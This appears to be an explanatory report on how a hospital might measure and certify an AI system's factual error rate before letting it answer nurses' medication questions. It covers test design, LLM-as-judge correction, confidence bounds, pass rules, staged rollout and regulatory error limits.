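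Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and cars that are 90% safer will be ready in 10 years. Switching everyone now to cars that are 10% safer would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 before the better cars arrived. But if early crashes caused a backlash that delayed the better cars by two years, 1,600 more people would die during the delay. Liu and colleagues think such a backlash is possible. The early benefit would also be much smaller if only 11% of people were willing to use the cars, as in the American survey. RAND's argument is strong if early release speeds up progress and people use the cars, but much weaker otherwise.

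Unfamiliarity with AI may partly explain the public's stricter limits. Aversion has faded as AI has spread, and 41% of the dermatologists surveyed by Partridge and colleagues said they lacked the experience to judge AI's accuracy in diagnosing skin cancer. But familiarity may not be enough to change people's minds. The people studied by Dietvorst and colleagues became less willing to use the model after seeing how it performed, and the patients surveyed by Clinton and colleagues who said they knew most about AI tended to value an AI second reader less. Patients may also have reasons for wanting a human that have nothing to do with error rates. Where there are enough staff, a hospital can let those patients choose a human reader without denying AI to everyone else.

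## How is factual error measured before a system is approved?

A limit on errors is useful only if someone can measure how often the system is wrong. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to answer the questions about giving medicines that nurses now phone a pharmacist to ask. Before approving the system, the hospital needs to know its error rate on those questions, and will probably have to run its own test to find out.

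### Choosing the questions

The hospital first has to write down the intended use: who will ask, about which patients, and how the answer will be used. A description such as "nurses on adult wards, who will act on the answer without phoning a pharmacist" is specific enough to test. An error rate measured for that use wouldn't apply to children's wards, where doses often depend on weight, or to patients asking from home.

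The best source of questions is probably a log of what nurses have asked the pharmacist, in their own words and with details missing. Small changes in wording can change the error rate a lot. When *PhantomBench* asked six models what a non-existent term meant, they made something up 33.4% of the time, compared with 16.2% when it asked whether the term existed.

A random sample would include few of the most dangerous questions. If 2% of questions concern high-risk medicines such as insulin, a sample of 500 would contain about 10 of them. The hospital can add more, as long as it later weights the results to match the real mix. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, used this method to check AI translations of Buddhist scriptures from Pali. Metzger ranked 46,479 translations by how risky they looked, took all of the top 500, and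 sampled 500 from each of five lower bands. A panel of three AI models found major errors in 6.9% of the sample. The top 500 made up a sixth of the sample but only about 1% of all the translations, so Metzger weighted each band by its real size and estimated that 2.9% of all the translations had a major error.

The figure was 28% in the riskiest band. The hospital should therefore report the rate for high-risk medicines next to the weighted average, which would mostly reflect the ordinary questions.

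### Collecting and judging the answers

Before anyone sees the AI's answers, the hospital chooses the unit for counting errors and sets a severity scale, with examples for each level. The whole answer is a sensible unit here because a nurse acts on all of it. Pharmacists also list what a safe answer to each question must contain. They do this beforehand because reading the AI's answers could influence what they consider necessary.

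The answers must come from the exact product that the nurses will use, with the same model, settings, instructions and drug database. Settings alone can make a large difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 on its general index of AI ability at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, which cost ten times as much per task. A hospital that tested the highest setting but bought the lowest would know little about how accurate its product was.

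Experts should judge the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test of medical AI, reports a material risk of bias because one organisation was behind the test cases, the AI system and the physicians who reviewed the work, and the physicians' review wasn't blind. The hospital could mix the AI's answers with pharmacists' answers in the same format, which would also give it a human baseline. Reviewers may still recognise the AI by its style.

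Several reviewers should read each answer, and the group or another expert should then decide which of the reported errors are real and how severe each one is. This is better than taking a majority vote, which also worked poorly with the cell images. If three reviewers each independently notice 60% of the errors, a majority vote will catch only 65% of them, while collecting every error that any reviewer reports will catch 94%.

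The final report should give errors, omissions and abstentions separately, because two models with the same accuracy can have different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the subjects. But Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%.

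### Checking claim by claim

Reviewers can judge a short answer as a whole, but a long report may contain dozens of claims. The usual way to check long texts comes from FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which splits a text into single claims, or *atomic facts*, and reports what share of them a knowledge source supports. For example, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two atomic facts.

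*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains that FActScore's method of extracting facts works only for biographies. SAFE, published in 2024, extended the approach to other subjects. SAFE rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense by itself, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and searches the web for evidence about the rest.

Each of these steps can distort the error rate. Song and colleagues argued that SAFE's relevance check also drops many verifiable claims. Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a later tool called FaStFact saves time by extracting claims from larger chunks of text and skipping some searches when the model is already confident. Skipping a search risks approving a false claim when the model is confident but wrong. The choice of evidence also affects the measured error rate, so the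 hospital should check claims against the drug reference it uses rather than web search results.

These tools generally miss omissions. An answer with 20 true claims scores 100% even if it leaves out that the drug is dangerous with another medicine the patient takes. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) notes that such tools mostly measure *precision*, the share of the claims made that are correct. Finding omissions requires measuring *recall*, the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes.

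*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures both, and can also weight each necessary fact by its importance. Suppose a safe answer needs ten facts, and the pharmacists give the warning about the other medicine a weight of 10 and the other nine facts a weight of 1 each. An answer that omits only the warning has a recall of 90%, but a weighted recall of 9/19, or 47%. The weighted figure is much closer to how a pharmacist would judge the answer. However, the omission is counted only if someone thought to include the warning when writing the list.

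### Using a language model as the judge

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers often have a language model do it. This model judge also makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of faulty answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of error-free answers that it passes. The rate it reports is therefore a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

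Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the formula for model judges and add a confidence interval.

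If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95% and it flags 8% of answers, the true error rate is 0.03/0.90, or about 3.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 33 are wrong. The judge flags 32 of these, but also 48 of the 967 correct ones, so most of its flags are false alarms. It would flag about 5% of answers even from a system that never made a mistake.

Sensitivity and specificity must be estimated from a *calibration set*, a collection of answers that both human experts and the model judge have assessed. Small mistakes in these estimates can change the result considerably. In the example, the error rate would be 1.1% if the true specificity were 93%, and 5.4% if it were 97%. Specificity matters most when errors are rare, so the experts need to assess plenty of error-free answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 answers that contain errors and 10 that don't, then using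 the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then applied the correction to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming that it was equally reliable on all of them.

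A judge's error rates can change when it marks a different system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two model judges mark exam answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fiedler measured each judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the number the correction formula divides by, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the estimates about elevenfold. In one comparison, reusing a single calibration for both models made the more accurate model look clearly worse.

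Fiedler got more stable results from a method called PPI++. It starts with the error rate that experts found in the calibration set, then adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on that set differ from its verdicts on the whole test. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased when the calibration answers are of a different kind from the test answers. The hospital can largely avoid both problems by calibrating on a random sample of the answers it is testing, and repeating this whenever the product changes.

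The correction is much less useful for very strict limits. With a true error rate of 0.05%, the invented medical limit from earlier, 10,000 answers would contain 5 errors, but a judge with 95% specificity would also flag about 500 good answers. It is safer to use the judge as a filter, with experts checking everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. In the example with 1,000 answers, the experts would read the 80 flagged answers and find 32 errors, then use the sample to estimate how many more the judge missed. The sample is especially important for omissions, which model judges often miss.

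### Counting severe errors

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) studied the severity of errors in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AI judges scored the models' answers to 10,000 questions on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication), in half-point steps. Getting the year of a major event wrong scores 2, and inventing a court case scores 4.

Models with similar error rates could differ a lot in how severe their errors were. Qwen3-Next-80B made errors on 59.2% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 60.7%. These rates are high partly because many of the questions were traps. But at severity 3 or above, Llama made about 9,750 errors per million questions and Qwen about 3,250.

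Seventeen of the models had *heavy-tailed* severity by Wang's definition, meaning that severe errors were more common than they would be if each step up the scale reduced the number of errors by the same factor. Minor errors were more common but did not predict severe ones well. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The hospital therefore has to look for severe errors directly, on the hard questions where they are likely to occur.

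Wang's main measure is how steeply the number of errors falls as severity rises. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. However, a different slope doesn't necessarily mean more severe errors. In Wang's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had very different slopes but almost exactly the same number of errors at severity 3 or above, about 4,260 per million questions. The number of severe errors is therefore more useful for deciding whether to approve a system.

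The AI judges also exaggerated severity. In a pilot with 100 answers, they flagged about five times as many severe errors (scores of 2.5 and above) as a human expert did. The published rates imply that the judges flagged 11 answers and the expert only 2, so the factor of five is very uncertain. The judges caught both of the expert's severe errors, but two cases are too few to show that they rarely miss one.

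A larger check also found that the judges exaggerated errors. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored as 2 and thought 33.5% deserved a 0 or 0.5. Some of these answers were correct but cautiously worded, or rounded differently from the reference answer. People made the same mistake less often (13.7%).

The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as three human raters, with a correlation of 0.89, so they may be good enough for choosing between systems, but not for deciding whether a system meets a fixed limit on severe errors. Using several human raters helps with that decision because averaging their severity scores makes the result more reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of three.

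Models can also judge the severity of errors differently from people. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which 25 students rated picture descriptions that each contained one mistake. On a 100-point scale, the students scored descriptions with the wrong clothing colour 16 points lower than those with the wrong age. GPT-4o, now an old model, rated the two about equally.

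Wang's scale measures how badly an answer would mislead a reader, but the hospital needs one that measures how much harm the answer would do. Pharmacists should confirm every error that a judge flags as severe.

### Why general test scores are not enough

Developers and testing companies publish scores on general tests of factual accuracy, but these are no substitute for testing a model on the nurses' questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience and has a net score of 46, according to Artificial Analysis. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 22% of the questions wrong. Its error rate on the nurses' questions could be higher or lower.

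The test described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is deliberately hard. The researchers tried out the questions on leading models and kept a set that was difficult enough. Models have to answer from memory, without searching. One sample question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and made other changes, and the average net score for the same models fell by 2 points.

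Selecting hard questions can greatly raise the measured error rate. Suppose a system gets 200 of 10,000 everyday questions wrong, or 2%. If a test keeps only the 500 hardest questions, and the system gets 150 of them wrong, the system's error rate on the test is 30%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that starts with questions many users care about, then keeps only those that are hard for models.

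A general test can also make a system look better than it is in practice. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short-answer questions. Its paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), leaves open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. A test with one-word answers also gives a system little chance to make the mistake of leaving out a warning.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, is closer to what a hospital needs, because physicians wrote criteria for judging each conversation. But *Medmarks* (2026) points out that most of the conversations are synthetic. The criteria also cover things like communication quality, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the answers contain a factual error.

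A newer version, HealthBench Professional, uses conversations physicians wrote based on tasks they bring to ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), about a third of the examples come from physicians trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. This makes the test better for comparing strong models but worse for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use.

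The marking criteria can be faulty too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an AI judge to examine the criteria in HealthBench Professional. The judge flagged 29.6% of them for combining several requirements and 65.4% for being misaligned or too rigid. These percentages may be too high, since AI judges tend to flag too much. If a criterion worth 9 points combines three requirements, an answer that meets two may get nothing, but it would get 6 points if each requirement were worth 3 points separately.

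#### Wrong answer keys

Some tests mark correct answers as wrong because their answer keys contain errors. If 3% of the key is wrong, a flawless system will appear to make errors 3% of the time and would fail a 1% limit. SimpleQA contained incorrect answers, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some errors in answer keys had been carried over uncorrected from older tests, and that other questions had no single best answer.

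One way to find mistakes in a test's answer key is to look for questions on which many models give the same answer but the key gives a different one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) did this for cybersecurity tests, flagging a question when at least half of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. An AI model then searched authoritative sources and concluded that the key was wrong for 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked. The share among all questions is probably much lower, because only suspicious questions were flagged.

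The hospital could have its pharmacists recheck the answer key wherever the AI disagrees with it. They should also recheck some questions where the two agree, because both may be wrong, and rechecking only the disagreements could raise the AI's score but never lower it.

#### Leaked questions and unrealistic prompts

If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may have learned the answers without being any better at similar questions. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps most of its AA-Omniscience questions private. When it released the new version, models' scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. This is weak evidence that nothing had leaked, because the company had chosen the public questions to give matching results. Later comparisons will be more informative, because a leak is a likely explanation if scores rise faster on the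 public questions than on the private ones.

The instructions in a test may also differ from those in the product. AA-Omniscience tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A customer service company might instead tell the same model to be as helpful as possible, which could make it guess more often.

General tests are still useful for deciding which systems to try first. For the final test, the hospital should keep its own questions secret from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the product to answer them. If a system fails and the vendor improves it, the hospital should test the new version on fresh questions.

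## How many test cases are needed, and what result should count as a pass?

Suppose the hospital tests its system on 250 of the nurses' questions, and the pharmacists find no errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. A system that is wrong once in 200 answers would answer all 250 questions correctly more than a quarter of the time. Before approving the system, the hospital needs to know how high the true error rate could be.

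### What a clean test shows

The *upper confidence bound* is the highest true error rate compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test finds no errors, the 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. This approximation works well for more than about 30 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

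If the hospital finds no errors in 250 cases, it has shown only that the error rate is below about 1.2% (the bound is 3/250). Each error it finds raises the number of cases needed.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate under 1% | Cases needed to show a rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3/*n* | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4.7/*n* | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6.3/*n* | 628 | about 6,300 |

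For 500 cases, *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army report on reliability testing, gives exact upper bounds on the error rate of 0.6% with no errors, 0.9% with one and 1.3% with two. Under a 1% limit, the hospital could therefore accept one error in 500 answers but not two, even though two errors would be an observed rate of only 0.4%.

All of this assumes that the pharmacists notice every error. (When an imperfect AI judge does the checking, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to adjust the pass mark.)

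### Giving a good system a fair chance

A small test with a strict pass mark keeps out bad systems, but it also rejects many good ones. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without an error. The chance that a good system passes is called the test's *power*, and 80% is a common target. To reach that target for this system, the hospital would need about 1,940 questions and could allow up to 12 errors.

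The hospital should choose these numbers before the test begins. Suppose it starts with 299 cases, extends the test to 473 if it finds one error, and extends it to 628 if it finds a second. Each pass mark used alone would keep the chance of passing a system with an error rate of exactly 1% within the 5% the hospital meant to allow, but using all three in turn raises that chance to about 9%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the planned checks. Passing at the first of three checks would then take 408 error-free cases instead of 299.

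Letting a vendor resubmit a failed system causes the same problem, even with fresh questions each time. If the vendor's changes made no difference, a system with a 1% error rate would have more than a one in five chance of passing at least one of five tests. The hospital could require more clean cases at each new attempt, or ask the vendor to show what it fixed.

### Three kinds of pass rule

An *absolute ceiling* requires the upper bound on the AI's error rate to be below a fixed limit. *Superiority* requires the AI to be clearly better than people doing the same work. *Non-inferiority* allows it to be worse than them, but only by less than a margin chosen in advance. The table shows how many answers each rule needs for 80% power if people get 5% of answers wrong. In every row, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

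| Pass rule | AI's true error rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 7% | 5% | roughly 900 from the AI |
| Non-inferiority with a 2-point margin | 5% | about 1,470 each from the AI and from people |
| Superiority | 3% | about 1,180 each |
| Superiority | 4% | about 5,300 each |

A ceiling is the easiest to test because it doesn't need any human answers, but an AI that is worse than the staff could pass, or one that is better could fail. Requiring superiority makes sense when the AI's only advantage is accuracy. If the AI is also faster or cheaper, the hospital may accept one that is about as accurate as its pharmacists, so non-inferiority makes more sense.

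The non-inferiority figure comes from a standard formula. With *h* for the human error rate, *e* for the AI's and *m* for the margin, the number of answers needed from each side is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*h*(1 − *h*) + *e*(1 − *e*)] / *m*²

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test and the 0.842 to 80% power. With *h* and *e* both at 5% and *m* at 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 1,470. If the pharmacists made 74 errors in 1,470 answers, the AI could make up to 83 and still pass.

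The hospital can save a lot of work by giving both sides the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question, because some questions are hard for everyone and this shared difficulty cancels out. About 880 shared questions would be enough if the correlation between the two sets of scores were 0.4, which is close to the 0.41 that an earlier study found between the errors of human committees and AI.

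Tests that measure the size of each error can be smaller still. *Multimodal large language model versus emergency physicians for burn assessment* compared an AI model with physicians at estimating how much of the body surface each of 64 burns covered. The AI was non-inferior because the upper bound on the median difference in error was 0.5 percentage points, within the margin of 3. It would also have passed with a margin of 1 point. However, the median difference can stay small even when a few errors are very large.

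A trial can fail to find a difference without showing non-inferiority. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that AI helped. To test for non-inferiority, someone would have to compare the 8% with a margin. When failures are this rare, even large trials can miss a useful improvement. Showing a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 8,500 patients in each group, or more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

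### How a generous margin lets a worse system pass

Non-inferiority testing comes from medicine. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2016), covers its use when a company can't run a superiority trial of a new drug. The margin largely determines what the result means, and whoever pays for the test has a reason to make it wide, since doubling it from 2 percentage points to 4 cuts the answers needed on each side from about 1,470 to about 370.

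A margin can also let an AI pass when it is worse than the staff. If the staff are wrong 5% of the time and the AI is wrong 7% of the time, the AI makes 40% more errors. With 1,470 answers on each side and a 4-point margin, it would still pass about three times in four. Even a small margin can be large compared with the human error rate. If people are wrong only 1% of the time, a 2-point margin could let through an AI that makes almost three times as many errors.

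The margin should depend on how much the AI's other benefits are worth. In the earlier law firm example, the saving justified an error rate about 1 point above the staff's. Testing with a 1-point margin would take about 5,900 answers each from the AI and the staff if they answered different questions. A firm that can't afford this could instead require the AI to be shown to be better than its staff, but this makes sense only if the firm expects the AI to be much better. Choosing a 2-point margin because the test is cheaper would mean accepting errors that cost more than the AI saves.

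Careless checking makes non-inferiority easier to show. Suppose people are wrong 5% of the time and the AI 8%, but reviewers notice only half the errors on each side. The measured rates are then 2.5% and 4%, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, which is inside a 2-point margin. In a superiority test, careless checking usually makes a real advantage harder to see.

Small increases in the error rate can also add up over several versions. If the hospital compares each new version with the previous one and allows an increase of 2 percentage points each time, the error rate could go from 5% to 7%, 9% and 11% without any version failing. Comparing every version with the original human baseline prevents this.

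### Cases that aren't independent

The rule of three assumes that test cases are independent, so that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. Real test cases often come in groups, such as several questions about one patient. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the uncertainty in a model's score was about three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With the same degree of grouping, 300 correct answers without an error would give about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate would be about 9% instead of 1%.

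Claims within one answer are also a group. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) explains that when a model misreads a requirement early in a response, the later parts that depend on it tend to fail together. The hospital therefore can't count 300 correct claims from 15 answers as 300 independent cases, and asking each of 100 questions three times doesn't produce 300 independent cases either.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles grouped data by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from the results and measuring how much the score varies. This doesn't work when a test finds no errors, because every draw will also contain none and the score won't vary. A safer method is to use one case from each group, as the burn study did in an extra check with one burn per patient. If the 300 questions concern 120 patients, the hospital can count them as 120 cases, which gives an upper bound of 2.5%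 on the error rate.

### Separate limits for groups and severe errors

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects. If 60 of 3,000 error-free cases involve patients with kidney disease, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% overall but about 5% for those patients. The hospital can collect more test questions about these patients or have a pharmacist keep answering such questions.

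*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a separate upper limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, in software that reads financial documents. A good overall score can't make up for exceeding one of these limits, and the organisation has to set them all before it sees any results.

Having many limits makes it harder for good systems to pass. A system with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten limits has only a 35% chance of meeting them all. Requiring a system to meet every limit doesn't increase the risk of wrongly approving a bad one. But the risk does increase if the hospital tests the AI on ten patient groups and approves it for whichever groups it passes for. If its error rate is exactly at the limit in every group, it has a 5% chance of passing for each group and about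 a 40% chance of passing for at least one. Dividing the 5% between the ten groups keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of error-free cases needed in each group from 299 to 528 for a 1% limit.

### Guaranteeing the error rate of accepted answers

A system that fails the test when it answers every question may still pass when it answers only the ones it is most confident about. The hospital could let it answer those and send the rest to a pharmacist. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a confidence score can rank answers well without certifying the error rate of the accepted ones. To certify that rate, Dong and Shinnou's method calculates an upper bound on it for each possible confidence cut-off.

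In an invented example, the hospital wants at most 2% of accepted answers to be wrong. It chooses four cut-offs before pharmacists check 1,000 answers. Because it tries four cut-offs, it divides the 5% risk of a wrong result by four and uses the stricter bound in the last column.

| Cut-off | Answers accepted | Errors among them | Bound for one cut-off | Bound corrected for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
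| Very strict | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Strict | 500 | 2 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Moderate | 700 | 7 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Loose | 900 | 20 | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The hospital picks the loosest cut-off with a corrected bound of 2% or less, so the AI answers about half the questions. Without the correction, the hospital would have chosen the moderate cut-off, and the AI would have answered about 70%.

The procedure has at least a 95% chance of either finding no acceptable cut-off or choosing one whose true error rate is within the limit. This guarantee covers the average over accepted answers, so an individual answer may be less than 98% likely to be right, and some groups of patients may get less protection than others. The guarantee no longer holds if the model or the mix of questions changes, for instance when a new drug arrives or nurses start asking harder questions because they got good answers to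 easy ones.

In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou do not correct for trying many cut-offs, because the error rate changes almost steadily as the cut-off moves. They rely instead on a method that tests cut-offs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, but their published procedure continues after a failure. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover their results, though the error rate among accepted answers usually stayed within the limit.

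The same experiments included a test of common-sense questions with a 5% error limit. Llama 3.1 8B got 27% of all the questions wrong but could answer 39% of them within the limit. Vicuna-7B got 41% wrong and had no acceptable cut-off in any of 100 trials. Vicuna-13B passed in only 14 trials, and its accepted answers in those trials were wrong 5.5% of the time on average, which is over the limit. When a system rarely passes, it may be mostly by luck, so a hospital should be suspicious of a system that passes after many failures.

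Small samples make certification even harder. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), one small model answered an unanswerable question in 1 of 28 accepted cases, an observed error rate of under 4%. But the upper bound on its true error rate was 16%, just above the 15% limit.

### Harms too rare to test for

To show that a fatal dosing error happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers, the hospital would need to check about 300,000 test cases and find no such errors. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours.

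Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test, in which no harm occurs, should shift the odds between a given rate of harm and half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean cases shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean cases shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

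Tests designed to provoke the failure can be far more efficient than ordinary cases. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a method makes unsafe systems fail 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. A single attempt without a failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 9, as much as about 4,400 ordinary cases without a failure would for a 0.1% harm. These percentages are made up. To find the real ones, a hospital would have to try its method on systems already known to be safe or unsafe. If both kinds fail equally often, the method provides no evidence about whether a system is safe.

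A separate safeguard may help more, such as ordinary software that blocks any dose above the maximum in the drug reference. If the AI suggests no overdoses in 3,000 test cases, the hospital could infer that fewer than 0.1% of its answers contain one. If the software blocks all of 299 planted overdoses, the hospital could infer that it misses fewer than 1%. Together, these results put the rate of overdoses that reach a nurse below 1 in 100,000, at about 90% confidence, with roughly 3,300 cases instead of 300,000. This works only if real overdoses are as easy to block as the planted ones. The software also wouldn't catch other fatal mistakes, such as recommending the wrong drug at a normal dose.

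### Releasing a system in stages

A hospital doesn't have to collect all its evidence before anyone uses the system. It can release the system in stages, with a *deployment gate* between them, meaning a rule fixed in advance that says which results allow the system more autonomy. (Utah's scheme for AI prescription renewals has stages of this kind.) Gates for severe errors might look like this:

| Stage | Who sees the AI's answers | Gate to the next stage | Upper bound on severe errors |
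|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored questions | Only the testers | At most 1 severe error in 500 answers | 0.9% |
| 2. Silent use on live questions | Only the testers | At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 3. Supervised use | A pharmacist, who approves each answer before the nurse sees it | At most 2 in 6,300 | 0.1% |
| 4. Direct use on two wards | Nurses, with pharmacists checking a random sample | Three months without a rollback | Depends on the sample |
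| 5. Direct use on all adult wards | Nurses, with the same checks | None | Depends on the sample |

The third stage provides thousands of cases while the AI is doing useful work, and a pharmacist can stop errors before they reach a patient. But if pharmacists notice only 80% of severe errors, the 0.1% bound rises to about 0.125%. Lonkar recommends recording whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed a correct output unnecessarily or passed on a case they couldn't settle. To find accepted errors, the hospital would need someone else to recheck a sample of approved answers.

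From the fourth stage on, the hospital needs a *rollback trigger*, a result that automatically returns the system to an earlier stage. Suppose the AI answers 2,000 questions a week, pharmacists check 200 of them at random, and a fault raises the severe error rate from 0.1% to 1%.

| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average time to detect the fault | Severe errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
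| 2 severe errors in a week's sample | 60% | 1.7 weeks | about 34 |
| 3 severe errors in a week's sample | 6% | 3.1 weeks | about 62 |

The false alarms add up because the hospital checks the data 52 times a year. The more sensitive trigger is still probably better, since a false alarm only means that pharmacists go back to approving every answer while someone investigates. If a rollback meant closing a service that had no substitute, the hospital might choose the less sensitive trigger or check a larger sample. Some events should trigger a rollback without any statistics, such as a single tenfold overdose that reaches a patient.

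The system should also go back to testing after a model update, because the earlier results apply to a different product. Lonkar calls this retesting *requalification*. If the vendor updates the model every month, the hospital may never collect enough cases on any one version, so its contract should let it keep a version until the next one has passed.

Retesting can take less work than the first test. The hospital can run the stored questions through both versions and have pharmacists check only the answers that differ in substance, since they have already checked the others. If 5% of the answers to 6,300 questions change, they have 315 to check. The hospital should also add some fresh questions, and then run the new version on live questions without showing nurses its answers before they start relying on it.

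## What numerical limits have regulators set, and what do they require of AI?

The hospital had to choose its own limit because the main EU and US rules on AI don't set a maximum error rate for text. Regulators in other fields have set such limits for decades, and the table lists four from the US.

| What the limit covers | What counts as an error | Limit | How anyone checks | What follows a breach |
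|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home glucose meters | A reading too far from the laboratory value | 5% of readings more than 15% out, 1% more than 20% out | A study with at least 350 users | The regulator may refuse to clear the meter |
| Medical laboratories | A wrong result on a test sample | Usually 1 in 5, but none for blood groups | Outside test samples three times a year | Retraining, then sanctions |
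| Aircraft systems | A failure that would kill at least two people | About 1 in a billion flight hours for each type of failure | Mostly analysis of the design | The aircraft doesn't get its certificate |
| Food assistance | Money paid wrongly | 6% of benefits | Reviews of a random sample of cases | The state pays part of the benefits |

### Blood tests at home and in the laboratory

People with diabetes use home blood glucose meters to decide what to eat and how much insulin to take. In *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020), the FDA asks manufacturers to show that 95% of readings are within 15% of a laboratory measurement and 99% are within 20%. If the laboratory value is 100, a reading between 85 and 115 is within the 15% limit.

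The study has to resemble ordinary use. Participants prick their own fingers and have only the printed instructions to help them, and at least a tenth must be new to glucose meters. The manufacturer has to submit every result and, for each reading more than 20% off, explain why the same error wouldn't endanger users over billions of tests. Few volunteers have extremely low or high glucose, so the manufacturer tests those levels separately with prepared blood samples.

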